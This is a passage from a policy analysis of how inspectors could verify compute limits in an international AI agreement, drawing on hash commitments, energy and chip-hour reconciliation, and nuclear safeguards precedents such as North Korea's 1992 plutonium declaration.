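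Confidentiality is less of an obstacle than volume. *Accountability of Things* (2023) describes a logging system in which the outside party receives only each record's hash and time, and learns nothing else about it. When inspectors need to read some records, the operator can reveal only those. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each record with its own key, so an auditor who investigates three entries out of a thousand receives three keys and cannot calculate the others. This protection fails if the auditor obtains the master key for the whole batch.

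### Renewing evidence as algorithms weaken

Inspectors may need to rely on a root years after the operator lodged it, when codebreakers have better methods. If someone finds a way to create two records with the same hash, an operator could prepare an honest version and a false one before lodging the root, and choose between them later. Replacing a record after lodging the root is much harder, because the new record has to match a hash that is already fixed. If the timestamping authority's signature algorithm fails, a forger can create a timestamp with any date.

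The remedy is to renew the evidence while the old algorithm is still secure. If the signature is weak, the authority signs the old timestamp again with a stronger algorithm, which proves that the timestamp existed before anyone could forge it. If the hash function is weak, the operator must also hash the original records again with a stronger function, which is another reason to keep them. Renewing the evidence after the algorithm fails is worthless, because by then nobody can tell a genuine timestamp from a forged one.

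This became more urgent on December 5, when Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement names no algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell from it which existing timestamps are at risk. The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards institute, which rely on different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027.

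*NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reports that Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, was briefed on the discovery and advised people to assume that it concerns anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves. Many digital signatures use these methods, but SHA-256 and Merkle trees do not. If Prince's advice is right, lodged roots would remain sound, but signed timestamps would need renewal soon.

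Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes that being able to change algorithms quickly matters more than trusting any one of them. An agreement could apply this by requiring two roots for each period, calculated with unrelated hash functions. The pair would take 64 bytes instead of 32, and a forger would have to defeat both functions at once. Several governments could also store their own copies of every root on the day it arrives. If their copies still match ten years later, proof of a root's date no longer depends on anyone's signature.

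## Comparing power, cooling and compute records to find a false history

Hashes that an operator lodged months ago prove that it has not changed a record since, but the record may have been false from the start. Inspectors can check for this by reconciliation, which means testing whether independent records of the same period agree within their margins of error. A working accelerator uses electricity, gives off heat and takes up chip-hours, and all three should match the work that the operator declares. An operator that falsifies one of these records has to falsify the others to match.

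### Balancing energy and time

Batteries and tanks of chilled water can store energy for a few hours, but over a month the heat that leaves a data center should equal the electricity that enters it:

electricity in = heat out

The left side includes power from the site's own generators. Only part of the electricity reaches the accelerators, so inspectors subtract the rest:

chip energy = facility energy − cooling − electrical losses − other equipment

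The other equipment is mainly ordinary processors, network switches and drives. Time has to balance as well:

chip-hours available = declared work + idle time + time out of service

Suppose an operator uses the whole reference facility for a 29-day training run and declares that it was idle. The table compares what happened with what the records would have to show to support that claim. The water figures assume that cooling towers remove all the heat by evaporation, which takes about 1.5 cubic meters of water per MWh.

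| Record | Actual value | Value for an idle site | Who usually keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity used | 97,000 MWh | 24,000 MWh | Electricity utility |
| Heat removed | 97,000 MWh | 24,000 MWh | Operator |
| Water evaporated | 146,000 m³ | 37,000 m³ | Water utility |
| Chip-hours used | 69 million | None | Operator |

The operator can change its scheduler and cooling logs without outside help. To make the false history consistent, it also needs one utility to hide 73,000 MWh and another to hide about 110,000 cubic meters of water, and archived thermal images may still show hot coolers. Inspectors must also check that the meters cover everything. Baker and colleagues suggest looking for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators, and checking the measured power against the site's cooling and electrical equipment.

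Agreement between records proves less when one organization controls them all. Fetter (1993), in *Nuclear Archaeology*, concluded that people who knew a plant for making nuclear material intimately could invent an internally consistent false history of it. A state that owns both utilities could do the same for a data center. In that case, the comparison needs at least one record that the state cannot alter, such as readings from the Verifier's own meter.

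### Three ways to account for computation

Even if inspectors trust the totals for energy and chip-hours, a FLOP limit requires them to work out how many operations the chips performed. Electrical measurements do not show this directly, because a chip's utilization can be anywhere from below 1% to around 90%. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to handle this, all forms of compute accounting, in which the Verifier compares the site's total with the declared work it has checked.

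The simplest way is to count the chip-hours during which accelerators were active, using electricity meters on the power units that feed the servers. The Verifier then calculates how many chip-hours the declared work should have taken:

chip-hours explained = declared FLOP / (peak FLOP per chip-hour × utilization)

If the operator declares a permitted run of 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilization, the formula gives 69 million chip-hours for that run. But if the operator had secretly reached 50%, the run would have taken only 56 million, leaving roughly 14 million, enough for a hidden run of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

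The Verifier should therefore assume a high utilization, but this makes honest operators who fall short of it look suspicious. If the Verifier assumes 50% and an operator reaches only 40%, a fifth of the run's chip-hours remain unexplained. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming the best utilization that operators can reach in practice and helping them reach it. This would mean sharing technical knowledge with a rival, though they expect the efficiency gains to be limited. They also advise against relying on the manufacturer's figure for peak speed, since a chipmaker might collude with an operator from the same country.

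Another way is to start from energy:

operations = ∫ P(t) × e(t) dt

Here P(t) is the accelerators' power at time t, e(t) is the number of operations they perform per joule, and the integral adds up the operations over the period. Suppose each accelerator at the reference facility draws 700 W, half of the 1.4 kW the site allows per accelerator. At 40% utilization, each performs 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so e is 4 × 10^14 / 700, or about 5.7 × 10^11 FLOP per joule. In 90 days the accelerators use about 151,000 MWh, or 5.4 × 10^14 joules, and perform 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

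The value of e depends on the type of work, so one power reading may fit a certain amount of training or a different amount of inference. Baker and colleagues show how an operator could exploit this if the Verifier accepted any explanation for which the operator can produce the results. Suppose one server's power reading fits either 100 units of task A or 200 of task B, while another's fits either 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator does 200 units of B on the first server and 200 of A on the second, but declares 100 of A on the first and 100 of B on the second. Both declarations fit the power readings, and half the work stays hidden. The Verifier can prevent this by accepting only explanations that make efficient use of the servers as a group.

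Training software often saves memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later, so the chips perform more operations than the model strictly needs. Repeating the whole forward pass (the calculation of the model's output) adds a third more operations. If the Verifier allows for these extra operations, an operator that skips them could hide a run a third as large as the one it declared. Forbidding the recalculation would make training much less efficient. Inference normally repeats nothing, so the energy method suits it better.

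The Verifier can also compare physical signatures instead of counting operations. A signature is the way a server's power or network traffic varies over time. The Verifier accepts declared chip-hours only if the signature matches what the declared work should produce. Kimpson's current sensor does something similar for a single chip. The Verifier can learn the expected signature by running the work on similar chips of its own. Combined with the chip-hour formula, this comparison might also expose an operator that had secretly improved its utilization, because better software would probably change the signature. But Baker and colleagues leave open whether an operator could fit the declared work into fewer chip-hours and still imitate the work's usual signature.

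### Where the errors come from

Several things affect how much computation corresponds to a given amount of energy or time.

| Source of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Utilization | Assuming 40% when the operator reached 50% misses a fifth of the operations |
| Number format | An H100 can do about twice as many 8-bit as 16-bit operations per second |
| Clock speed | Slowing the chips by 10% could give about 23% more operations per joule |
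| Temperature | Hotter chips leak more current, so the same work takes more energy |
| Other equipment | A 5% error in its power and that of the cooling is a 5% error in chip power |

The figure for clock speed is based on the rough rule that power rises with the cube of the speed. The last row is based on the same assumption as above, that the accelerators draw half of the site's power. Metering the accelerators directly would remove the error from that assumption, but inspectors would need thousands of meters. The cooling records also have errors. If the cooling water warms by 10 °C on its way through the building, a thermometer error of half a degree changes the calculated heat by 5%.

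A total error of 5% would therefore be a good result. It is close to the 6% that Dean and Larsen forecast for audits of company compute logs, and nobody has demonstrated either figure at a real site.

### What a 5% error can hide

The reference facility can perform about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days and 1.26 × 10^27 in a year, so a forbidden run takes up a much smaller share of the yearly total than of the 90-day total.

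| Size of the run | Share of 90 days' capacity | Share of a year's capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 32% | 7.9% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3.2% | 0.8% |

If the balance has a standard error of 5% of capacity, the smaller run can't be distinguished from error in either a quarterly or a yearly balance. The larger run is more than six times the error in a quarterly balance, but only 1.6 times the error in a yearly one. As with device counters, a longer period includes more ordinary work, which increases the error while the run stays the same size.

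Inspectors also have to decide how large a gap justifies an accusation. The IAEA recommends a very low probability of false alarms and gives 1% as an example. With a normally distributed 5% error, a 1% false alarm rate requires a threshold of 11.6% of capacity. The 10^26 FLOP run would then almost certainly set off an alarm in a quarterly balance, but would have only a 23% chance in a yearly one. For the 10^25 FLOP run, the chances are about 5% in a quarterly balance and 1.5% in a yearly one.

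Lowering the threshold to 3.2% would give inspectors a 50% chance of catching the smaller run in a quarterly balance, but an honest site would then have a 26% chance of a false alarm each quarter. Inspectors responsible for 100 sites would face about 100 false alarms a year, and would soon stop taking them seriously.

### Balancing each day or the whole year

Inspectors who visit once a year can still balance each day separately, however long ago it was, if the electricity, cooling and job records all have dates. A 10^24 FLOP run that takes under seven hours uses 29% of one day's capacity, nearly six times a 5% error. With undated records, such as the running totals in drives and accelerators, inspectors can make only one balance for each period between readings.

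Daily balances create many more chances for a false alarm. With 100 sites, inspectors would have 36,500 balances a year, so a 1% false-alarm rate would mean 365 false alarms. To reduce this to about one a year, they would have to raise the alarm threshold to four times the error, or 20% of a day's capacity. They would still have a 96% chance of catching the seven-hour run.

An operator that knows about the daily balances can spread the run out. A 10^26 FLOP run that lasts a year takes 7.9% of each day's capacity, well below the threshold. If the errors vary independently from day to day, averaging over the year reduces them from 5% to about 0.3%, and the run becomes obvious. But, as with chip wear, errors that all the measurements share do not average out. If the Verifier's estimate of utilization is 5% too low all year, the yearly balance is also wrong by about 5%.

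Nuclear inspectors have faced the same choice. *Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material* (Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg, 1985) examines how best to detect small losses at a plant that separates plutonium from used fuel. If a thief spreads the losses in whatever way is hardest to detect, a single balance over the whole period gives the highest guaranteed chance of detection. Shorter periods reveal a loss sooner. Avenhaus and colleagues warn against using every available test at once, because that would produce too many false alarms. AI inspectors could reasonably use a daily and a yearly balance, with a single limit on false alarms across both. The nuclear tests assume that the operator's data are genuine, which an AI inspectorate would have to check separately.

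A violator does not need to falsify the totals if the measurement error is large enough. The IAEA describes a diverter who removes nuclear material, records the removal correctly and relies on measurement uncertainty to explain the gap. The diverter can also narrow the gap with entries that nobody verifies, such as material declared as waste. A data center operator could use crashed jobs in the same way, because they may leave no result for inspectors to check by re-running them. At the reference facility, declaring that 5% of chip-hours were lost to crashes would cover 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP in a quarter.

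### North Korea's plutonium declaration

In 1992, nuclear inspectors found a contradiction of this kind in North Korea. The country's safeguards agreement took effect that April, and in May it declared its nuclear material. It said it had separated plutonium from used reactor fuel only once, in 1990, using damaged fuel rods. The declared amount was about 90 g (Christensen, Huber and Jaffke, 2013, *Antineutrino reactor safeguards*).

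Plutonium's mix of isotopes depends on how long the fuel was in the reactor, and the decay products that build up after separation indicate its age. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste from the separation process. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the plutonium did not match the declared history of the fuel, and the plutonium and waste did not match each other or the claim of a single separation campaign.

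In a briefing published by the IAEA (1993), Hans Blix, then the agency's head, told the UN Security Council that the plutonium and waste were "like two gloves which don't match". There had to be undeclared plutonium that matched the waste and undeclared waste that matched the plutonium. The samples pointed to at least three reprocessing campaigns, in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

They could not show whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. Christensen and colleagues cite an estimate of up to 14 kg, enough for two or more bombs. To settle the question, inspectors wanted samples from two suspected waste sites. Plutonium itself is easy to hide, but separating one kilogram leaves about 200 cubic meters of waste. Satellite images showed that one site was a building with a concealed lower floor and that the other had been covered with earth and planted with trees. North Korea said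 both were military sites and refused access. In April 1993, the IAEA's board found the country in breach of its agreement.

Inspectors lost another opportunity in 1994, when North Korea unloaded the reactor. Fuel near the center of a reactor core undergoes more fission than fuel at the edge. Inspectors could have measured about 300 of the 8,000 fuel elements, noted where each had been, and worked out whether the operators had replaced much of the fuel in 1989. But the operators removed the fuel very quickly and apparently destroyed the information about its position on purpose. Years later, after North Korea had disabled the IAEA's monitoring equipment, the agency's *Report by the Director General* stated that the agency still could not verify the 1992 declaration. The mismatch had been enough to discredit the declaration, but inspectors needed further access to determine how much plutonium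 was missing.

### Estimating a reactor's lifetime production

Fetter had proposed a way to estimate plutonium production without relying on the operator's records. Plutonium forms in a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. Other neutrons strike the permanent parts of the core, such as the graphite blocks that slow neutrons in some reactors, and change atoms in those parts. The graphite stays in place for the reactor's whole life, so the changes add up.

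Fetter suggested measuring long-lived radioactive isotopes. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory developed a version that relies on ordinary impurities, such as boron and titanium. When neutrons use up one isotope of an impurity, the fraction left is approximately

N/N₀ = e^(−σF)

where N₀ is the original amount, N the amount left, σ the isotope's tendency to absorb neutrons and F the total number of neutrons that have passed through each unit of area. Inspectors drill samples from many points in the graphite, measure the isotopes and calculate F at each point. A computer model of the reactor then converts these values into the total amount of plutonium produced.

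*Establishing Confident Accounting for Russian Weapons Plutonium* (Wood, Reid and colleagues, 2002) describes a blind test at the Trawsfynydd power station in Wales. The researchers took 90 samples from one reactor without seeing its plutonium records. They estimated its lifetime production at 3.63 tonnes, with a standard error of 5.2%. Their figure was within 0.3% of the operator's. The close match was partly luck, so the standard error is a better guide to the method's accuracy. For other reactors, Wood and colleagues expected errors of roughly 2% to 7%, depending on how much inspectors know about the reactor's operation.

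Even a 5.2% error in 3.63 tonnes is about 190 kg, enough for nearly 50 bombs at 4 kg each. Inspectors also need the owner's cooperation, because they have to drill into the core. But the method works years after the reactor has shut down, and an owner cannot easily tamper with the result.

Computing has no equivalent of the graphite because operations leave no chemical residue. Transistors do wear with use, but the wear reveals little about the type of work they did. Training's only unavoidable by-product is heat, which air or water carries away within minutes. Unless somebody measured the electricity or heat at the time, inspectors have nothing to reconcile later.

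### Training declared as inference

Comparing power, cooling and compute records can miss a false history even if every measurement is perfect. If an operator trains a forbidden model for 29 days and declares the work as inference, the figures for electricity, heat and chip-hours will be accurate and will agree with each other, because the operator misreported only the type of work.

Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem with enriched uranium. Power stations use low-enriched uranium, and bombs need highly enriched uranium. Fetter points out that a state could hide bomb material by declaring an amount of reactor fuel that would have taken the same raw uranium and enrichment effort. A tonne of leftover uranium could come from making 5.5 kg of bomb material or 220 kg of reactor fuel.

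The leftovers can expose the false label because they contain a rare isotope, uranium-234. Their ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-234 is 10% to 12% higher if the plant made bomb material. This ratio varies by about as much in natural uranium, so the test works best when inspectors know where the uranium came from. Sharp finds in *Applications and Limitations of Nuclear Archaeology in Uranium Enrichment Plants* that inspectors may still be able to tell the two products apart without knowing the source, although estimating their quantities is harder.

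For AI, the closest substitute for that isotope is the output of the declared work. Inference takes roughly 2 FLOP per parameter per token. If a trillion-parameter model uses all its parameters for every token, 10^26 FLOP of inference should have processed about 50 trillion tokens. As plain text, these would take about 200 TB, which fits on four large drives. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing such data would add 0.01% or less to the cost of inference. An operator may have an honest reason for lacking the data, since some companies offer customers a service that keeps none.

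If the operator does have the data, inspectors can re-run a random sample and compare the results. The operator must submit hashes of its outputs before inspectors choose the sample, so that it cannot generate answers only for the requests they pick. Three of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include re-runs of declared work. Baker and colleagues list six reasons why a re-run may not match even honestly reported work, from random sampling of words to rare hardware faults, and give a way to deal with each.

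Re-runs would also expose an operator that served customers a smaller model than it declared, which the customers might not notice. If inference used 80% of the reference facility and the real model needed only half the declared computation, the operator would free 40% of the site's compute, or about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in a quarter.

Network and power records offer a separate check. Scher and Thiergart point out that accelerators answering different batches of requests have little need to communicate, unlike those that train a model together. During inference, chips also draw more power while reading a request than while writing the answer, when memory speed limits them. Records from inside the site could show whether the chips were training or running inference, and a fast power meter of the kind Kimpson and colleagues propose could detect the regular power pattern of training from outside.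 Newer training methods that need less communication could weaken the network evidence.

Reinforcement learning consists largely of generating text, so re-runs are more useful here than power readings. The weights change throughout training, so the text would match the declared model less and less. Weight snapshots would also show this change, if the accelerators could save them.

Employees can also expose a false label. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors let them privately check the declarations about their own work. An engineer who spent the month restarting a training job would know that the site was not serving customers.

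A false label is hardest to detect when the agreement allows some training. If an operator declared a forbidden run as a series of smaller permitted ones, the records of energy, heat and chip-hours would agree, and the power draw would vary over time as it does in training. Only the checkpoints or training transcripts could show that each run had continued from the last.

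## Rules on keeping evidence and timing visits

An operator that trains a forbidden model as a series of permitted runs can protect itself by deleting the checkpoints that connect the runs. An agreement can discourage this by listing the records operators must keep and making the loss of any of them a violation in itself.

### What operators would have to keep

The duty could start with records companies already have. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud providers report each customer's total FLOP twice a year, supported by allocation logs, billing records and usage metrics. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, suggests inventories of chips, memory, storage, network equipment and cooling systems, modeled on the itemized lists of nuclear material that states send to the IAEA. Krawec considers this hard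 to achieve soon because no international body has the power to demand such inventories.

Inspectors who arrive late also need evidence of what the chips computed. The table gives the storage the reference facility would need for the main records.

| Record | Storage needed | What its loss could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Job records | 7 GB a year | Which work used the chips |
| Power readings, twice a second | 250 MB a year | The rhythm of training |
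| Inference output | 200 TB for 10^26 FLOP | That the declared inference never took place |
| Checkpoints, if a random draw selects which to keep | About 4,800 TB for a 29-day run | That the declared training was invented |
| First and last checkpoint of every run | 28 TB per run | That several permitted runs were really one |
| Failed accelerators and drives | Shelf space | That working hardware went to another site |

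Cost is a weak objection to most of this, since 4,800 TB fits on about 80 large flash drives.

A retention period of, say, six months would fail if inspectors could not return in time, as happened in Iran after June 2025. A safer rule would let the operator delete a record only after inspectors have visited and closed the period it covers.

### Missing evidence as a violation

A duty to retain evidence would make wiping drives a violation in itself, so a violator could not escape one charge this way without incurring another. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could define a party's refusal to cooperate as a procedural violation, or that the other parties could presume it is hiding a substantive one, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. Either approach could apply to missing records.

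If the procedural penalty is small, a violator will prefer it. Let S be the penalty for a forbidden run, M the penalty for missing records, and q the chance that the records would prove the run if the operator kept them. Erasing them pays whenever

M < q × S

If q is 80%, M must be at least 80% of S to remove the incentive. An honest operator whose storage burned down would then pay almost as much as a violator.

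A fairer rule would make the penalty depend on the size of the gap. The Verifier could treat every chip-hour without records as if it had been used for forbidden training. If an eight-chip server lost a week's records, only 1,344 chip-hours would be missing, far too few for a 10^26 FLOP run. A gap of 69 million chip-hours could hide a run of that size, so the operator would face the penalty for such a run. The rule works less well with a 10^24 FLOP limit, because a much smaller gap could hide a forbidden run.

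A gap in a site's records is stronger evidence of cheating when honest operators rarely lose theirs. Suppose that 1% of sites cheat in a quarter and all of them erase the evidence, while 2% of honest sites lose their records by accident. Out of 10,000 sites, 100 cheating sites and 198 honest ones would have gaps, so only a third of the gaps would come from cheating. If every site had to keep a second copy in another building, and accidents struck the two copies independently, only about four honest sites would lose both. About 96% of gaps would then come from cheating. That share would be lower if a single fault, such as a bad software update, could delete both copies.

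Secrecy is a more serious objection than cost. Baker and colleagues note that inference data may include medical records or classified intelligence, and that storing it risks leaks and may conflict with data protection law. They suggest keeping it only briefly, perhaps for days, especially if checks find no discrepancies, but that would be too short for quarterly visits. They also suggest that the operator submit hashes of all the data and keep only a small sample that the Verifier picks, which suits late inspection better. A 1% sample would reduce 200 TB to 2 TB. Large customers could also store their own data and hand it over on request.

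Daley (2026) doubts in *Proving the Negative* that such measures can fully resolve the conflict, because each additional assurance may expose strategically valuable information, and limiting that exposure leaves more uncertainty about compliance.

### Iraq's undocumented destruction and Iran's cleaned sites

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles under international supervision. That summer, Iraq secretly destroyed many of the weapons it had not declared and kept few records. When it later admitted this, it could not prove how much it had destroyed.

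Inspectors could settle part of the question from physical remains. They eventually accounted for all but two of the 819 Scud missiles Iraq had imported. Chemicals poured onto the ground were much harder to measure, and in 2003 inspectors still could not confirm Iraq's claim that it had dumped 1.5 tonnes of the nerve agent VX. The United States and Britain used such gaps in their case for invading. In 2004, the US-led Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991.

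Iraq had broken the rules by destroying weapons without supervision, but the missing records did not mean that it still had the weapons. This is a reason for an AI agreement to penalize missing records without claiming to know what they would have shown, and to let operators destroy old drives and accelerators only under supervision. The Security Council made a similar demand in August 1991, when it told Iraq to stop destroying relevant material without the inspectors' consent, but much of it was already gone.

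Iran's cleanup of three undeclared sites did not remove all the evidence. Iran demolished most of the buildings at one of them, Varamin, in 2004, and razed or cleared the other two more recently. When the IAEA sampled the sites in 2019 and 2020, it found particles of processed uranium at all three. Those at Varamin had survived for about 16 years. Cleaning can still help a violator. At Parchin, a military site that Iran had heavily altered before the IAEA sampled it in 2015, inspectors found only two such particles, too few to draw a conclusion.

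A data center has no equivalent of these particles. But satellite images of the demolition in Iran also drew attention to the sites. AI inspectors could look for similar signs of a cleanup, such as blank drives or gaps in the inventory. These signs would be evidence only of erasure, so inspectors could act on them only if the agreement prohibited erasure.

### How much warning inspectors give

Treaties give the inspected state hours or days to prepare. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* governs visits that one state requests because it suspects another of breaking the treaty. The inspected state learns the location at least 12 hours before the team arrives in the country. It then has up to 108 hours to provide access, though the limit for most declared sites is about 27 hours. For routine visits to chemical plants, the US rules in *Notification,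 Duration and Frequency of Inspections* list notice periods of 24 to 120 hours. The IAEA's Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in states that accept it, requires 24 hours' notice, or two hours if inspectors are already at the site for another inspection.

| Type of visit | Warning | What an operator could do in that time |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA, inspectors already on site | 2 hours | Pause a run, copy the model and erase every flash drive |
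| IAEA, other visits | 24 hours | Also overwrite the flash drives or swap 1,000 of them |
| Chemical weapons challenge, most declared sites | About 39 hours | Also overwrite the hard disks |
| Chemical weapons challenge, undeclared site | Up to 120 hours | Also replace most of the accelerators |

The challenge inspection figures assume that the team arrives exactly 12 hours after the notice. The hardware figures assume that ten technicians each swap a drive every two minutes, and that 100 technicians each take an hour to replace the accelerators in one server. At that rate, replacing all the accelerators would take 125 hours.

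Shorter notice therefore does little to protect stored files, but it makes hardware swaps harder. Commitments protect the job records better than short notice does.

Some of the chemical weapons rules would be useless or harmful in a data center. Inspectors may record and check vehicles that leave the site, but they may not search people, who could carry out a model on a pocket-sized drive. The inspected state may also cover computers and log them off to protect secrets.

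Under New START, the 2010 nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, advance notice of an inspection was less useful because inspectors didn't name the site until after they landed. They then had four hours to name it, according to *New START ABA*, an article-by-article analysis of the treaty. If too few of a base's missiles or bombers were present, the inspectors could choose another site, or leave without using up one of their yearly inspections. An AI agreement could apply the same rule when an operator has switched off most of its accelerators, citing maintenance.

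Wasil and colleagues cite New START's 18 inspections a year as a possible model, but data centers would need many more visits than that. If a country had 100 large data centers, 18 visits a year would reach each one about once every five and a half years, and few traces last that long.

### The same run under three sets of rules

Suppose the operator of the reference facility carries out a 10^26 FLOP training run in 29 days and declares it as inference. If the operator knows the inspection schedule, it starts the run the day after a visit.

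| Inspection rules | What the violator must falsify | Deadline | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly announced visits, no preparation | Job records | 336 days after the run | Almost any run declared as inference |
| Quarterly visits, retention duties, counter readings | Job records and inference output | 61 days after the run | Runs declared as permitted training, and most runs below 10^25 FLOP |
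| Random short-notice visits, daily commitments, sealed meters | The same records, and the power rhythm | The end of each day of the run | Runs declared as permitted training, and runs at undeclared sites |

With yearly visits, inspectors would find a site that is serving customers. The drives would no longer hold checkpoints, and there would be no earlier counter readings to compare with the current ones. An American utility may still have its detailed meter readings, which it must keep for a year, but those from the start of the training run would be about to expire. Even complete readings would contradict the operator only if it had said the site was idle. Inspectors would have to rely on a mistake, such as a forgotten backup, or on an employee who tells them about the run.

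**Quarterly visits.** Inspectors compare serial numbers and usage counters with those from their last visit, so the operator cannot easily swap drives or claim that the accelerators were off. The counters do not show that the chips trained a model. The retained output is more useful because the operator must produce about 50 trillion tokens to support its claim, which would take the whole site another 29 days to generate. The operator has 61 days before the next visit, but it also needs output for the work it declares in that time.

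The operator could spread 61 days' output over all 90 days and claim that inefficient software had kept utilization at 27% instead of 40%. If the Verifier expects 40%, about a third of the quarter's chip-hours remain unexplained. The operator could instead delete the output and say it had promised its customers to do so, but the rule on missing evidence would then apply.

**Random visits.** If each day has a 1 in 90 chance of a visit, inspectors have a 28% chance of arriving during the run. That is slightly lower than with quarterly visits and a random start date, but the operator cannot lower it by choosing when to start. The operator can still pause the run after receiving notice, so the visit is mainly useful for testing stored records.

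Daily commitments make those records much harder to falsify. An operator that claims its chips were running inference must submit hashes of the output each evening. If the chips were training instead, the operator has no output to hash, and it cannot supply the output later. It would need a second data center of about the same size to generate the output in time. Otherwise, a handful of random checks would probably expose the training run.

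The sealed meter provides independent evidence, as long as it is fast enough and no battery masks the pattern of training. Evidence must also be kept longer if visits are random than if they are quarterly. If inspectors have a 1 in 90 chance of visiting each day, there is a 13% chance that they do not come for 180 days.

### What employees remember

People who worked on a training run can still remember it after the drives are wiped. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors named in the GPT-4 paper, 529 in the Llama 3 paper and 1,254 in the Gemini paper. These lists probably leave out others who could notice a violation, such as data center maintenance staff.

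Interviews can reveal contradictions even when nobody wants to report anything. If 5% of a company's 2,000 employees knew about a forbidden run, inspectors who interviewed 60 employees at random would have about a 95% chance of reaching at least one who knew. If only 20 employees knew, the chance would fall to about 45%. An employee who knew could still lie.

Potential whistleblowers need a way to speak without their employer finding out. Baker and colleagues propose that companies regularly send employees to a nearby building that the Verifier has secured. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so nobody outside could tell who had made a report. Rewards and asylum could encourage people to come forward. To discourage false accusations, the Verifier could pay rewards only when other evidence confirms a report.

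Witnesses are unlikely to remember a run's exact FLOP count, but they can tell inspectors which month's records to open. A state can limit what witnesses know by dividing the work among small, loyal teams. Baker and colleagues also expect that automation could reduce the number of people involved, though some managers and maintenance staff would probably remain.

### Continuous monitoring and periodic visits

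Several recent proposals favor continuous monitoring over periodic visits. After examining 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties, Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a global network to monitor power grids, chip exports and cloud services. Unusual computing activity would automatically trigger an inspection. They want the trigger to be automatic because states often fail to request challenge inspections when the suspect has a powerful ally. Continuous monitoring can also detect a training run before the model is finished.

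Inspectors could monitor AI companies without new devices. AI Frontiers proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's AI companies, with read-only access to messages, work logs, code and computing data. It argues for doing this soon because companies already collect most of this information. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points to similar arrangements in the United States, where the nuclear regulator stations at least two inspectors at every nuclear power plant and a banking regulator keeps staff at the largest banks. It says continuous assessment of AI developers is probably justified already, but warns that evaluators who stay for years may lose their independence. Colleagues from outside could review their findings as a check.

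The main argument for periodic visits is that they are less intrusive. Foreign inspectors who read a company's messages every day will learn far more than those who come for a few days each quarter. AI Frontiers argues that rival states can already steal many of the company's secrets, but a government may not want to make the theft easier. Under New START, Russia refused to restore permanent American monitoring at its Votkinsk missile factory and instead agreed to give 48 hours' notice before a missile left the plant, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*.

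Visits can also begin sooner than most technical monitoring. Ansari rates physical inspections as deployable now but labor-intensive. The strictest audit Ansari describes combines short-notice visits, destructive hardware tests and continuous monitoring, and is not yet feasible.

In practice, the two approaches overlap. Computation leaves no lasting trace, so most designs that make late inspection work require installing something before the run, such as a sealed meter, snapshot firmware or a system for depositing hashes. The same meter can send its readings to the Verifier immediately or store them until the next visit. In the quarterly example, storing them would delay detection until 61 days after the run. The operator could destroy the meter in the meantime, though inspectors would notice that when they arrived.

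A live connection removes this delay, but the operator must trust that it carries only the agreed information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests using data diodes, devices that let data travel in only one direction. A diode could continuously send out a small, agreed amount of information, such as confirmation that a data center is still running an approved model, without letting the Verifier send commands into the site.
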